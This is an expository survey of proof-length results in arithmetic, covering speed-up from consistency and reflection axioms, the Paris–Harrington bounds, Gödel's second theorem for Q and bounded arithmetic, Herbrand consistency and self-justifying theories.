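The lower bound on symbols also strengthens Gödel's second theorem. Suppose I is a cut in T, and T proves that there is no contradiction of length x for any x in I. Solovay's shortcut gives a proof of I(n) with about (log n)² symbols, and hence a proof of Con_T(n) of about the same length. Friedman's bound rules out proofs that short. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its consistency even for the lengths in a cut, however small.

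A more striking consequence concerns nonstandard models of PA, which satisfy all the axioms of PA but have extra elements larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, .... If PA is consistent, some of these models contain a "proof" of a contradiction, because PA does not prove Con_PA. Such a proof has a nonstandard code, so no one could write it down. In *On the Structure of Initial Segments of Models of Arithmetic*, Krajíček and Pudlák (1989) ask how early in a model such a proof can appear.

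Krajíček and Pudlák's "On the structure of initial segments of models of arithmetic" shows that for any countable nonstandard model M of PA, and any nonstandard elements a and c of M with c ≤ a, there is a model K of PA that is identical to M up to a but contains a proof of a contradiction from PA. This holds even if M satisfies Con_PA. The proof has at most a^c symbols, and its code is below 2^(a^c). Since c can be any nonstandard element, a^c can be only slightly larger than all of the ordinary powers a, a², a³ and so on, so the proof's length need not be far above a. Petr Hájek and Solovay had earlier obtained weaker results of this kind.

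The proof applies Pudlák's lower bound inside M. If M has a contradiction of length a^k for some ordinary number k, K can be M. Otherwise, we choose c small enough for the lower bound to apply. Every proof of Con_PA(a^c) in M then has more than a^(εc) symbols, which is more than a^m for every ordinary number m.

The next step uses the theory T, which consists of PA, the basic arithmetical facts about the elements of M up to 2^a, and the negation of Con_PA(a^c). In M, each of these arithmetical facts has a proof of at most a^m symbols, for some ordinary m. If T were inconsistent, these proofs would combine into a proof of Con_PA(a^c) of about the same length, which the lower bound rules out. So T is consistent and has a model. The omitting types theorem, a standard tool of model theory, gives such a model with no new elements below a.

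Krajíček and Pudlák prove that a^c is the best possible bound for models K that keep enough of M above a, but their proof relies on an assumption about complexity classes that nobody had proved or ruled out. If K only has to agree with M up to a, a different unproved assumption gives a much shorter contradiction, of length (log a)^c.

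## How much shorter proofs become when a consistency or reflection axiom is added

In a consistent theory T, any proof of Con_T(n) has at least n^ε symbols, but adding Con_T as an axiom allows a proof of about log n symbols. This is an example of speed-up, in which a stronger theory has much shorter proofs of some theorems that the weaker theory also proves. Gödel announced the first result of this kind in a 1936 note, without proof.

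### Gödel's claim about lines

Gödel compared arithmetics of different orders. Let Z_0 be PA, which is only about numbers. Z_1 adds sets of numbers, Z_2 adds sets of those sets, and so on. As Buss states the claim, no computable function bounds the length of the shortest Z_i-proof of a theorem in terms of the length of its Z_(i+1)-proof. For example, some theorem of PA has a Z_1-proof of length x but no PA-proof of length 2^x or less.

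Gödel measured length in lines. Mostowski in 1952, and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski in 1971, proved versions of his result for length in symbols, but the version for lines was harder to prove. Rohit Parikh proved it for Z_1 and PA in 1973, and Buss explains the argument in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*. Z_1 proves Con_PA, so it can prove every sentence Con_PA(n) within the same fixed number of lines by substituting numerals. PA cannot do this if Kreisel's conjecture holds for PA.

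Parikh proved the conjecture for a version of PA in which successor is the only function symbol, and addition and multiplication are relations. Every term is then a string of successor symbols in front of 0 or a variable. Finding terms that fit a given pattern of rules means solving equations about the number of successor symbols in each term, and these equations involve only addition. Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, settles every such question. So if each φ(n) has a proof of at most k lines, PA proves that every φ(n) has such a proof. PA also proves that these proofs have true conclusions, because their formulas have limited complexity, and it therefore proves ∀x φ(x).

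The speed-up in Parikh's theorem is unbounded because Z_1 proves every formula in an infinite family within a fixed number of lines, while PA has no such bound. A fixed bound is impossible when length is counted in symbols, since only finitely many proofs have at most k symbols.

Parikh later extended the result to all orders, and Krajíček gave a proof in 1989, but neither covered the usual language with + and · as function symbols. Buss (1994) proved the result for that language in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*. Bounded consistency statements do not seem to work in this case, so he used sentences that are each equivalent to the statement that they have no short Z_i-proof. He also gave a second proof that avoids self-reference.

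Line counts depend heavily on the choice of axioms. One can axiomatize PA by the sentences A ∧ (k = k), where k is the code of an ordinary PA-proof of A. Each theorem A then has a proof of a few lines, which states the axiom and drops k = k. But if the numeral for k consists of k successor symbols, the axiom is far longer than the proof it replaces. Parikh excluded such systems by allowing only finitely many axiom schemas. Cavagnetto (2005), in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, showed that some theory has unbounded speed-up in lines over PA while proving exactly the same sentences in PA's language.

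### Any unprovable axiom shortens some proofs

*Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, 1971) gives a general result, with a very short proof, for proof length measured in symbols. Let φ be a sentence for which T + ¬φ is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide which sentences this theory proves. Then for every computable function f, some theorem of T has a proof of some length x in T + φ but no proof of length f(x) or less in T.

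Pudlak gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose a computable function f bounds the length of T-proofs in terms of the length of proofs in T + φ. We may take f to be increasing.

1. Let ψ be any sentence. T + φ proves φ ∨ ψ almost immediately, by stating the axiom φ and then weakening it. This takes some number s of symbols, roughly the combined length of φ and φ ∨ ψ.
2. T + ¬φ proves ψ exactly if T proves φ ∨ ψ.
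3. If T proves φ ∨ ψ, our assumption gives a T-proof of at most f(s) symbols.
4. To find out whether T + ¬φ proves ψ, we can therefore check every string of at most f(s) symbols to see if it is a T-proof of φ ∨ ψ. But this is an algorithm that decides T + ¬φ, and no such algorithm exists.

Now let φ be Con_T. If T is consistent, so is T + ¬Con_T, by Gödel's second theorem. T + ¬Con_T is then undecidable, because every consistent theory that contains Robinson's Q is undecidable. Adding Con_T to T therefore shortens some proofs by more than any computable function.

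Adding any sentence that T does not prove has the same effect as adding Con_T. For example, adding the false sentence ¬Con_PA to PA also shortens some proofs beyond any computable bound, so a large reduction in proof length is no evidence that the new axiom is true. The theorem also does not guarantee that the shortened proofs are interesting. The ones in the argument prove "Con_T or ψ" from Con_T alone, so they give no information about ψ.

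### Bounded consistency as an explicit example

The lower bound on proofs of Con_T(n) gives particular theorems that have only long proofs in T but short proofs in T + Con_T, where it is enough to substitute the numeral for n into the new axiom. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument does not produce a particular example.

If n = 10^30, then n has 100 binary digits and its numeral has about 600 symbols. With Con_T as an axiom, the proof that T has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols consists of the axiom, the substitution and a few logical steps. Without the axiom, Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)² for proofs with the C-rule gives about 10^26 symbols, ignoring constants. Increasing n from 10^30 to 10^60 adds about 600 symbols to the numeral but multiplies the lower bound for T by more than 10^29.

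We can widen that exponential gap by using a short description of a much larger number. Let f be an increasing function such that f(x) = y is easy to verify and T proves that f is total, meaning that f(x) has a value for every x. Write Con_T(f(n)) for the sentence "there is a y such that f(n) = y and Con_T(y)". Pudlak shows that any proof of this sentence in T has at least f(n)^δ symbols, for some δ > 0, but that T + Con_T has a proof with only about log n symbols. With T = PA, f(n) = 2^n and n = 1,000, this is essentially the sentence Chow asked about on the FOM list, and it has a short proof once we add Con_PA. The method works only for functions that T proves total, so the savings are smaller than the ones Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski obtained, but we know which sentences they apply to.

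Pudlak finds such results "rather disturbing" for anyone who hopes to explain why famous problems are hard. Even if someone proved that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in ZF, adding Con_ZF, an axiom that most users of ZF would accept, might give a short one. He therefore suggests also studying weak theories and asking which of them are adequate for which problems. Shorter proofs would also matter to an agent that can only search for proofs up to a fixed length, since a new axiom could let it prove theorems whose proofs in its old theory exceed that length.

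### Sets with classes, and numbers with sets

Proofs can become much shorter even if the stronger theory proves nothing new in the weaker theory's language. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) extends ZF with classes, collections that may be too big to be sets, but proves exactly the same sentences about sets. ACA_0 likewise extends PA with sets of numbers and an axiom that every formula whose quantifiers range only over numbers defines a set, but proves the same sentences about numbers.

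ACA_0 therefore does not prove Con_PA, but it can prove Con_PA(n) for enormous values of n with relatively few symbols. PA needs a different formula True_d for each depth d, whereas in ACA_0 a truth definition can be a set, so one formula can cover all depths. Let I(x) be "there is a set that contains exactly the true arithmetical sentences of depth at most x". ACA_0 proves I(0), and it proves that I(x) implies I(x + 1), because the set for depth x can be used to define the next one. It cannot prove that I(x) holds for all x, since it has no induction for formulas that quantify over sets. It does prove that I(x) implies Con_PA(x).

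It remains to show that I holds of very large numbers. Solovay's shortcut gives a formula J that implies I and is closed under addition. Let I_1(x) be the claim that J holds of 2^x. If J holds of 2^x, it holds of 2^x + 2^x = 2^(x+1), so I_1 is again a cut. Repeating the construction about n times gives a cut that contains 0, and thus a proof that I holds of 2_n, a tower of n twos. Here 2_3 = 16, 2_4 = 65,536 and 2_5 = 2^65,536, a number of almost 20,000 digits. The proof's length is polynomial in n if one keeps the nested formulas short.

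Solovay found a cut of this kind in GB, and GB proves that Con_ZF(x) holds for every x in the cut. Pudlak derives the following bounds.

| Sentence | Length of the shortest proof in GB | Length of the shortest proof in ZF |
|---|---|---|
| Con_ZF(2_n) | at most of order n² | at least (2_n)^ε, for some ε > 0 |
| Con_ZF(2_5) | at most 25 times a constant | at least 10^197, if ε were 1/100 |

For a GB-proof of length m, the gap is a tower whose height is of order √m. Solovay proved a matching upper bound in 1990, so the gap can't be much larger than this for any sentence about sets. Some computable limit must exist, because every sentence about sets that GB proves also has a ZF-proof, which a search will eventually find.

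### What reflection adds to consistency

A theory may have a short proof that a sentence A is provable even if every proof of A in the theory is very long. Parikh constructed such sentences for PA in 1971, and the gap between the two lengths can be any primitive recursive function, such as an exponential or a tower of exponentials. The sentences Con_T(f(n)) are also examples, since T proves □Con_T(f(n)) in about log n symbols. Pudlak explains that this proof works by cases. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, and if T is consistent, it can prove Con_T(f(n)) by checking all proofs up to length f(n). The argument is short because it shows that a proof exists without carrying out the check.

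Adding the reflection axiom □A → A turns the short proof of □A into a short proof of A. For sentences of the form "for every x, ...", where each case is a finite check, Con_T is enough. If such a sentence A were false, T could refute it by verifying a counterexample, so T would be inconsistent if it also proved A. Hence Con_T implies □A → A for these sentences.

For existential sentences, reflection is stronger than consistency. Let RFN_T be the axiom that every existential sentence provable in T is true, where "existential" again means that the sentence can be verified by finding a number and checking it. RFN_T implies Con_T, since an inconsistent T would prove 0 = 1, which is false. It also implies that T + Con_T is consistent. Otherwise T would prove the existential sentence ¬Con_T, which would then be true, contradicting Con_T. By Gödel's second theorem, T + Con_T therefore does not prove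 RFN_T.

Let U be T + Con_T. Proofs of Con_U(n) in U need at least n^ε symbols, just as proofs of Con_T(n) in T do, but in T + RFN_T they need only about log n symbols. Adding RFN_T therefore gives a further speed-up over adding Con_T.

Reflection can also make new functions provably total, which a true consistency axiom cannot do. Suppose that PA + Con_PA proves that a computable function f has a value for every x. PA then proves that for every x there is either a value f(x) or a proof of a contradiction in PA, so it proves that a search for one or the other always ends. Since PA has no proof of a contradiction, the search always finds f(x). PA + RFN_PA, however, proves that the function F_ε0 is total, and F_ε0 eventually outgrows every function that PA proves total.

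F_ε0 belongs to a hierarchy of functions that starts with F_0(x) = x + 1. To compute F_(k+1)(x), one starts with x and applies F_k to it x + 1 times. So F_1(2) is 5, F_2(2) is 23, and F_3(2) has about 121 million digits. The hierarchy continues with infinite ordinals as indices, and F_ε0 comes after all the functions in it that PA can prove total.

### The Paris–Harrington principle

The examples so far are sentences that logicians invented. *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (Freund 2016) studies one from ordinary combinatorics. The principle says that for any k, m and n there is an N such that, however we colour the n-element subsets of {0, ..., N − 1} with k colours, some subset of {0, ..., N − 1} has at least m elements, has at least as many elements as its smallest member, and has all its n-element subsets the same colour. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington showed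 in 1977 that PA does not prove this for all k, m and n together.

For particular values of k, m and n, even Q proves that a suitable N exists, because one can name N and check every colouring. The question is again how long the proof must be. Let IΣ_j be PA with induction only for formulas that have at most j alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is". Freund's two lower bounds take m = n + 1. His results measure a proof by its Gödel number instead of its number of symbols, but this makes little difference here, because the logarithm of such a huge number is still huge.

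| Induction available | Number of colours | Gödel number of the shortest proof |
|---|---|---|
| IΣ_(n−1) | any fixed k | at most a primitive recursive function of k, m and n |
| IΣ_(n−2) | 10^(35(n−2)²) | more than F_ε0(n − 3), for all large enough n |
| IΣ_(n−3) | 8 | more than F_ε0(n − 4), for all large enough n |

The result in the first row formalizes a known combinatorial argument. When Freund wrote, it was an open question whether 8 colours also force long proofs in IΣ_(n−2). Full PA also has the shorter proofs because it includes all the induction they use, so the long proofs appear only when we restrict induction.

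One extra level of induction has this effect because it includes a reflection axiom, since IΣ_(j+1) proves that existential theorems of IΣ_j are true. Reflection also explains the lower bounds. If a theory U proves reflection for T, then U proves the totality of some function g that turns any T-proof of "there is an N such that ..." into a specific N with that property. A small proof therefore gives an N that is not too large, so if the smallest such N is enormous, every T-proof of the statement must be enormous too.

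This argument applies to a single theory, but in the table the amount of induction grows with n. Freund therefore uses "slow proofs", an idea he takes from a consistency statement that Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann introduced in 2013. A slow proof is an ordinary proof in IΣ_(j+1) together with the number F_ε0(j), which acts as a penalty for using complicated induction axioms. Suppose an IΣ_(n−2)-proof in the second row had a Gödel number of at most F_ε0(n − 3). Adding the penalty F_ε0(n − 3) would give a slow proof that is not much larger. Reflection for slow proofs is weak enough that, for large n, the resulting N would be smaller than F_ε0(n − 2). But Jussi Ketonen and Solovay showed in 1981 that N must be at least about that large, so no such proof exists.

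Freund takes this to mean that the IΣ_(n−2)-proofs cannot all follow one natural idea. If they did, we should be able to confirm by elementary reasoning that the idea produces a correct proof for each n, but such reasoning cannot prove that a function growing this fast is total. The argument is informal, and he offers no formal test for when a sequence of proofs is natural.

Freund also grants that "large enough" may mean so large that the result has no practical significance. In 1985, Harvey Friedman had already published a specific example for a much stronger theory, an existential sentence whose proofs in that theory all have at least 2_1000 symbols, where 2_1000 is a tower of a thousand twos. In principle, one could verify his claim by checking every shorter string. Freund's bounds give no specific number, but they hold for any standard way of coding proofs, and the choice of coding changes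 only how large "large enough" is.

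## Gödel's second theorem in weak and bounded arithmetic

Restricting induction can make proofs enormously longer, as in Freund's results. It also raises the question of how little arithmetic a theory can contain for Gödel's second theorem to still apply. Part of Gödel's argument is carried out inside the theory and requires D2 and D3, which may fail for a weak theory. A very weak theory may still be unable to prove its own consistency, but perhaps only because it proves so little. Robinson's Q, for example, does not even prove that x + y = y + x.

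### A contradiction with no first step

The usual proof of Gödel's second theorem does not work for Q, which lacks D3. Richard Zach, in *The Second Incompleteness Theorem for Weak Theories*, explains that Q proves too few general statements because it has no induction.

Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson proved in 1976 that Q does not prove Con_Q. They built a model of arithmetic that contains a "proof" of a contradiction, rather than repairing Gödel's argument. Visser (2026) points out in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson* that their method shows much more. Their model satisfies PA⁻, which extends Q with the usual algebraic laws, such as x + y = y + x, but has no induction. PA⁻ does not even prove the consistency of a theory Visser calls BeSh, which has only two sentences, ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥. Its axiom is ⊥ → ⊥, and its only rule is modus ponens, which gives ⊥ from ⊥ and ⊥ → ⊥.

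BeSh is obviously consistent. Any ⊥ in a proof needs an earlier ⊥, so nothing could justify the first one. But this argument assumes that there is a first ⊥, and without induction PA⁻ cannot prove that. Bezboruah and Shepherdson's model contains a sequence that looks like this:

⊥ → ⊥, ⊥ → ⊥, ⊥ → ⊥, … …, ⊥, ⊥, ⊥.

Infinitely many copies of the axiom come first, followed by infinitely many copies of ⊥, with a last ⊥ but no first one. Every ⊥ has another ⊥ before it, so every line obeys the rules.

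Kreisel objected that a formula cannot express provability in a theory that does not prove simple properties of proofs, so Con_Q does not express the consistency of Q when we are working in Q. Bezboruah and Shepherdson agreed that their result was "devoid of any philosophical interest" and presented it as a technical challenge. Visser thinks they conceded too much, because Con_Q can be a statement about the natural numbers whichever theory we use to prove it. Similarly, a theorem of set theory keeps its meaning when we ask whether it can be proved without the axiom of choice.

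Visser defends the meaning of Con_Q in his reply, but the result is quite different from Gödel's. BeSh cannot express anything about itself, and a little induction is enough to prove it consistent. Visser is inclined to regard the two theorems as different results that happen to coincide for Q.

His paper also proves a new version, using a code for strings that goes back to Jakob Nielsen and Andrei Markov. Let A and B be the matrices with rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (1, 1). Every 2×2 matrix of non-negative integers with determinant 1 is a product of As and Bs in exactly one way, so each such matrix codes a string. The code for the number n is B followed by n As, and a proof is a product of these blocks.

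Visser starts with a nonstandard model and takes a matrix that codes *a* copies of the axiom ⊥ → ⊥ followed by *b* copies of ⊥, where *a* and *b* are infinitely large. This is not a proof in the original model, because the first ⊥ does not follow from the lines before it. He then discards most of the model's numbers, keeping the four entries of the whole matrix but not all the entries of the matrix for the first *a* lines. The smaller model therefore has no point where the axioms stop and the ⊥s begin, so in that model the matrix does code a proof.

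Visser worked with ChatGPT on the lemma that one of these entries disappears, and credits ChatGPT with an early form of one step. The smaller model satisfies PA⁻ together with every true universal sentence, such as the sentence that no two positive cubes sum to a cube. Adding all these truths to PA⁻ therefore does not make up for the missing induction.

### Syntax that a weak theory can handle

Gödel's own argument works in S^1_2, Buss's theory of bounded arithmetic. The operations on formulas and proofs that the argument needs run in polynomial time, so the theory can handle them. *Efficient Metamathematics* (Verbrugge 1993) gives the details.

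The functions that a theory proves total limit what it can do with proofs. By a theorem of Parikh, if IΔ0 proves that a function with a simple definition is total, the function's output is at most a constant factor longer than its input in binary. S_2 is the union of the theories S^1_2, S^2_2, S^3_2 and so on, which have induction for increasingly complicated bounded formulas. If S_2 proves such a function total, the output can be polynomially longer than the input. Apart from its language, S_2 is the same theory as IΔ0+Ω1, where Ω1 is the axiom that for every x there is a number of about the size of x^(log x).

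D3 needs this polynomial growth because a proof that a proof exists may be polynomially longer than the original. Buss showed that if a property A(x) has short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time, then S^1_2 proves that whenever A(x) holds, A(x) has a proof of length polynomial in the length of x. D3 follows by taking A(x) to be "x codes a proof of φ".

A small case shows how the proof of Buss's theorem works. Suppose we want to prove that the numeral for b, with a successor symbol in front, equals the numeral for b + 1. If b is even, this follows almost immediately from the definition of binary numerals. If b is odd, then b = 2c + 1 and b + 1 = 2(c + 1), so we can use a proof of the same fact for c, which is about half of b. This takes at most log b rounds of about log b symbols each. For a number with 1,000 binary digits, the total is about a million symbols, ignoring constants.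 The textbook numeral for that number would have more than 10^300 symbols, and S^1_2 cannot prove that every number has a textbook numeral.

Because S^1_2 satisfies D1, D2 and D3, the usual proof of Löb's theorem works for it, and Gödel's second theorem follows. S^1_2 also proves the formalized version, which states that if S^1_2 is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

### Cuts and the route down to Q

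We can also extend Gödel's argument to Q by using cuts. A cut in a theory T defines an initial segment of the numbers that is closed under adding 1, but T may be unable to prove that this segment contains every number. PA can always prove by induction that it does, but weaker theories often cannot, and may prove facts about the numbers in a cut that they do not prove about all numbers.

Solovay's shortcut replaces a cut I with a smaller cut J that is closed under addition. Applying the same idea to multiplication gives a cut K, which consists of all x in J such that y·x is in J for every y in J. To get closure under x^(log x) as well, we first shorten K until 2^(2^y) exists and belongs to I for every y in K. The new cut consists of all x at most 2^(2^y) for some y in K. If x is at most 2^(2^y), then x^(log x) is at most 2^(2^(2y)), and 2y is also in K.

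This does not work for exponentiation. A cut can be short enough that 2^x, or even 2^(2^x), exists for every x in it, but these powers need not belong to the cut.

T interprets a theory S if we can translate S's language into T's so that T proves the translation of every axiom of S. One way to translate is to restrict all quantifiers to a suitable cut. Edward Nelson found a cut in Q on which the associative and distributive laws hold. Any finite set of induction axioms for bounded formulas holds on some shorter cut, and a truth definition for bounded formulas then covers all such axioms at once. Q therefore interprets IΔ0 and S^1_2, but not IΔ0+exp.

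Pudlák used this in *Cuts, consistency statements and interpretations* (1985) to extend Gödel's theorem. In Visser's formulation, no consistent theory T with a computable list of axioms interprets Q + Con_T. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose T does interpret Q + Con_T.
2. Q has a cut on which S^1_2 holds.
3. Con_T says that no number codes a T-proof of ⊥. If this is true of all numbers, it is true of the numbers in the cut.
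4. T therefore interprets S^1_2 + Con_T. Gödel's argument works in S^1_2, so T is inconsistent.

Taking T to be Q gives another proof that Q does not prove Con_Q. The same argument shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency even on a cut, and it does not need the length estimates in Friedman's bound.

Pudlák's method, unlike Bezboruah and Shepherdson's, also gives Löb's rule for Q, which says that if Q proves □A → A, then Q proves A. But Bezboruah and Shepherdson's method also covers a weaker theory, R, which does not prove Con_R. Pudlák's method cannot cover R, because R interprets R + Con_R if the bounds on quantifiers are written in a certain way. Visser therefore has good reason to distinguish the two theorems, even though both apply to Q.

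Cuts also limit what a theory can prove about its own inconsistency. Some consistent theories, such as PA + ¬Con_PA, prove that they are inconsistent. Visser's earlier paper *The unprovability of small inconsistency* (1993) shows that for every consistent sequential theory with finitely many axioms, there is a cut that the theory does not prove to contain a proof of a contradiction, so the theory cannot prove that such proofs occur among arbitrarily small numbers.

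### Even exponentiation does not prove that Q is consistent

Gödel's second theorem implies that IΔ0+exp does not prove its own consistency. Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris proved in *On the scheme of induction for bounded arithmetic formulas* (1987) that it does not prove the consistency of Q (Con_Q) either. This is much stronger, because Q has no induction and cannot interpret IΔ0+exp. PA does prove Con_Q, since Q is one of its finite fragments.

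The proof, as Verbrugge presents it, uses tableau proofs, which do not use the cut rule. A tableau proof starts from the axioms and the negation of the desired conclusion, breaks formulas into their parts, and reaches a contradiction in every case.

1. IΔ0+exp proves that no tableau proof derives a contradiction from IΔ0+Ω1. In a tableau proof with s stages, the relevant numbers are no larger than what we get by applying x^(log x) about s times to a small number. Exponentiation guarantees that a number this large exists. IΔ0+exp can then treat the numbers up to that point as a finite model and show by induction that at every stage some case is true in it.
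2. Turning an ordinary proof into a tableau proof takes about k iterated exponentials if every formula in the proof has at most k logical symbols. For each fixed k, IΔ0+exp can carry this out. It therefore proves Con(IΔ0, k), the sentence that no such proof derives a contradiction from IΔ0.
3. If IΔ0+exp proves a consistency statement, that statement already follows in IΔ0+Ω1 from Con(IΔ0, k) for some k.
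4. But for every k there is an n such that Con(IΔ0, n) does not follow from Con(IΔ0, k) in IΔ0+Ω1. So IΔ0+exp cannot prove the consistency of IΔ0, which would imply Con(IΔ0, n) for every n.
5. Q interprets IΔ0 on a cut, and IΔ0+Ω1 can verify this. The consistency of Q and that of IΔ0 are therefore provably equivalent, and IΔ0+exp does not prove Con_Q.

IΔ0+exp lacks a way to deal with all k at once. If we add the axiom that a tower of x twos exists for every x, the theory can prove that every ordinary proof has a cut-free version, and from this it proves Con_Q.

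Wilkie and Paris also showed that adding the consistency of IΔ0 to IΔ0+exp as an axiom is not enough to prove the consistency of IΔ0+exp.

### Proofs that use only bounded formulas

Whether the theories S^1_2, S^2_2, S^3_2 and so on differ in strength is an open problem. They collapse to a single theory exactly if bounded arithmetic proves a corresponding collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP (Beckmann and Yamagata, 2022, *On proving consistency of equational theories in Bounded Arithmetic*). A natural way to separate two theories is to find a consistency statement that only the stronger one proves. The Wilkie–Paris theorem is an obstacle to this approach, because S_2 is weaker than IΔ0+exp and so does not prove Con_Q, let alone the consistency of S^1_2.

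Pudlák showed in 1990 that S_2 does not prove even a weaker form of the consistency of S^1_2, which covers only proofs in which every formula is bounded. Such proofs cannot use Solovay's shortcut directly, because J(x) begins with an unbounded "for every z".

His proof uses estimates of proof length, as does his derivation of Gödel's theorem from Friedman's bound. To show that S_2 does not prove the general sentence about bounded-formula proofs of every length, it is enough to show that that sentence's instances for particular lengths n need proofs much longer than log n.

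In 1995, Buss and Aleksandar Ignjatović went further with a result about PV, Stephen Cook's equational theory with a function symbol for every polynomial-time algorithm. They showed that PV does not prove the consistency of the fragment left when its induction rule is removed. A 2020 post to the FOM list, *unprovability of consistency of a smaller theory*, cites their paper and the Wilkie–Paris theorem as examples of a theory that cannot prove a weaker one consistent.

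The fragment in Buss and Ignjatović's theorem includes propositional logic, so it can combine equations with "not" and "or". In 2002, Arnold Beckmann showed that S^1_2 does prove the consistency of theories that lack propositional logic and consist only of equations, with rules based on recursive definitions of their functions. His theories also had no induction and no substitution rule, which allows a variable in a proved equation to be replaced by any term. Yoriyuki Yamagata later added substitution, but his proof needed the stronger theory S^2_2. In 2022, Beckmann and Yamagata showed that S^1_2 is enough even with substitution.

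One could try to prove such a theory consistent by computing both sides of every equation in a proof and checking that they agree, but a fairly short term can have a value so large that S^1_2 cannot prove it exists. Beckmann and Yamagata therefore assign approximate values to the terms. These positive results are compatible with Buss and Ignjatović's theorem, but they put the boundary of what S^1_2 can prove consistent surprisingly low, somewhere between pure equations and equations with propositional logic.

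Bounded arithmetic can also prove facts about propositional proofs. *Induction rules in bounded arithmetic* (2018), by Emil Jeřábek, characterizes various forms of induction in terms of reflection principles for propositional calculi with quantifiers over truth values.

### Consistency without the cut rule

Another way to weaken consistency is to allow only cut-free proofs. Besides tableau proofs, logicians have studied Herbrand consistency, which is based on a theorem of Jacques Herbrand. One first replaces the existential quantifiers in the axioms with function symbols, so that "for every x there is a y greater than x" becomes "f(x) is greater than x". The theory is Herbrand consistent if no finite set of instances of the resulting axioms is contradictory in propositional logic.

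In standard mathematics, Herbrand consistency is equivalent to ordinary consistency. But a theory such as S_2 cannot prove the equivalence, because removing cuts can lengthen proofs too much. In such a theory, Herbrand consistency is the weaker claim. The Wilkie–Paris proof shows that cut-free and ordinary consistency can differ in this way, since IΔ0+exp proves the tableau consistency of IΔ0+Ω1 but not its ordinary consistency. Gödel's theorem for ordinary proofs therefore leaves open whether a weak theory can prove its own cut-free consistency.

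Zofia Adamowicz and Paweł Zbierski proved in 2001 that IΔ0+Ω2 does not prove its own Herbrand consistency. Ω2 is the axiom that a certain function, which grows faster than x^(log x) but more slowly than 2^x, is total. *Herbrand Consistency of Some Arithmetical Theories* (Salehi, 2010) summarizes a different argument that Adamowicz gave in 2002. Suppose a bounded formula holds of a number x, called a witness. If the theory is Herbrand consistent, one can build a model out of terms in which the formula has a witness of about log x instead. But Adamowicz also showed that a witness cannot always be shrunk in this way. A theory that contains IΔ0+Ω2 therefore cannot prove its own Herbrand consistency.

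Salehi extended the result to IΔ0+Ω1 and, after adapting the definition of Herbrand consistency, to IΔ0. In *Herbrand Consistency of Some Finite Fragments of Bounded Arithmetical Theories* (2011), he showed that IΔ0 does not prove the Herbrand consistency of a certain finite fragment of itself, or of a certain single sentence of the form "for every x, …" that it proves. Leszek Kołodziejczyk had proved a related result in 2006 about S_3, S_4 and so on, which are versions of S_2 with faster-growing functions. For some n, even the union of all these theories does not prove the Herbrand consistency of S^n_3, a fragment of S_3 with finitely many axioms.

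In 1981, Paris and Wilkie asked whether the tableau version of Gödel's second theorem holds for IΔ0. Dan Willard showed in 2002 that it does when IΔ0 is formulated with the axioms found in most textbooks. His *Passive induction and a solution to a Paris-Wilkie open question* extended this result to the axioms Paris and Wilkie used. But Willard also found slightly weaker theories that do prove their own cut-free consistency.

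### The provability logic of bounded arithmetic

D2, D3 and Löb's theorem are laws about □. The provability logic of a theory T consists of all the laws of this kind that T proves whatever sentences replace the letters. Solovay showed in 1976 that the provability logic of PA is Löb's logic, which consists of the laws that follow from D1, D2 and the formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□A → A) → □A. The same is true of IΔ0+exp. S^1_2 and IΔ0+Ω1 also prove every law of Löb's logic, but they might prove others.

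The difficulty is that Solovay's proof compares the codes of proofs, like Rosser's predicate. The theory must be able to show that if a codes a proof of one sentence and no number up to a codes a proof of another, then this fact is itself provable. Checking every number up to a takes exponentially many steps in the length of a. Verbrugge shows that if NP ≠ coNP, as most complexity theorists believe, bounded arithmetic cannot prove the general statement. (NP ≠ coNP means that in some propositional proof systems, and in fact in all of them, some tautologies have no proofs of polynomial length.)

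Verbrugge and Visser found a partial way around this, which they call the small reflection principle. For every sentence φ, IΔ0+Ω1 proves that for every x it is provable that

if some number up to x codes a proof of φ, then φ.

For each particular x, the principle is bounded reflection, but IΔ0+Ω1 cannot prove that the exponentially long check it relies on always exists. Verbrugge and Visser instead use cuts and partial truth definitions, as in Pudlák's upper bound, to get a short enough proof. The principle is enough to prove a formalized version of Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's first theorem in bounded arithmetic, but not Solovay's theorem.

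Alessandro Berarducci and Verbrugge used the principle to rule out some possible extra laws. If a modal formula has a suitably simple tree-like model, then it has an arithmetical translation that is consistent with bounded arithmetic, so the formula's negation cannot be a law. But these models do not cover every case, and Berarducci and Verbrugge left open what the provability logic of bounded arithmetic is.

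Visser's 2026 paper addresses the same question for PA⁻. With a suitable code for proofs, PA⁻ has D1, D2 and Löb's rule, though apparently not D3. These laws are enough to prove that any two sentences equivalent to their own unprovability are equivalent to each other, but not that such a sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA⁻, as it is in stronger theories. Visser conjectures that, with the matrix code, these laws and one for an additional operator defined from □ generate all the laws that PA⁻ proves.

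## Theories that prove their own consistency

Pudlák's form of Gödel's second theorem applies to every consistent theory that interprets Q and has a computable list of axioms. A consistent theory with such a list can therefore prove its own consistency only if it is too weak to interpret Q, or if its consistency statement covers only a restricted kind of proof, such as tableau proofs. Dan Willard, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Albany, published theories of both kinds, starting in 1993. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued since 2019 that even PA proves its own consistency, if we read consistency differently.

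### Adding the consistency statement as an axiom

Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls a theory self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. The first half is easy to arrange. For any theory T, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S that is equivalent to

there is no proof of 0 = 1 from T together with S.

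Adding S to T as an axiom gives a theory that proves its own consistency in one line. Stephen Kleene described sentences like S, but they are usually useless. For example, PA + S is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem, even if PA is consistent. Willard looked for a T that is weak enough for S to be true but still proves interesting facts about numbers.

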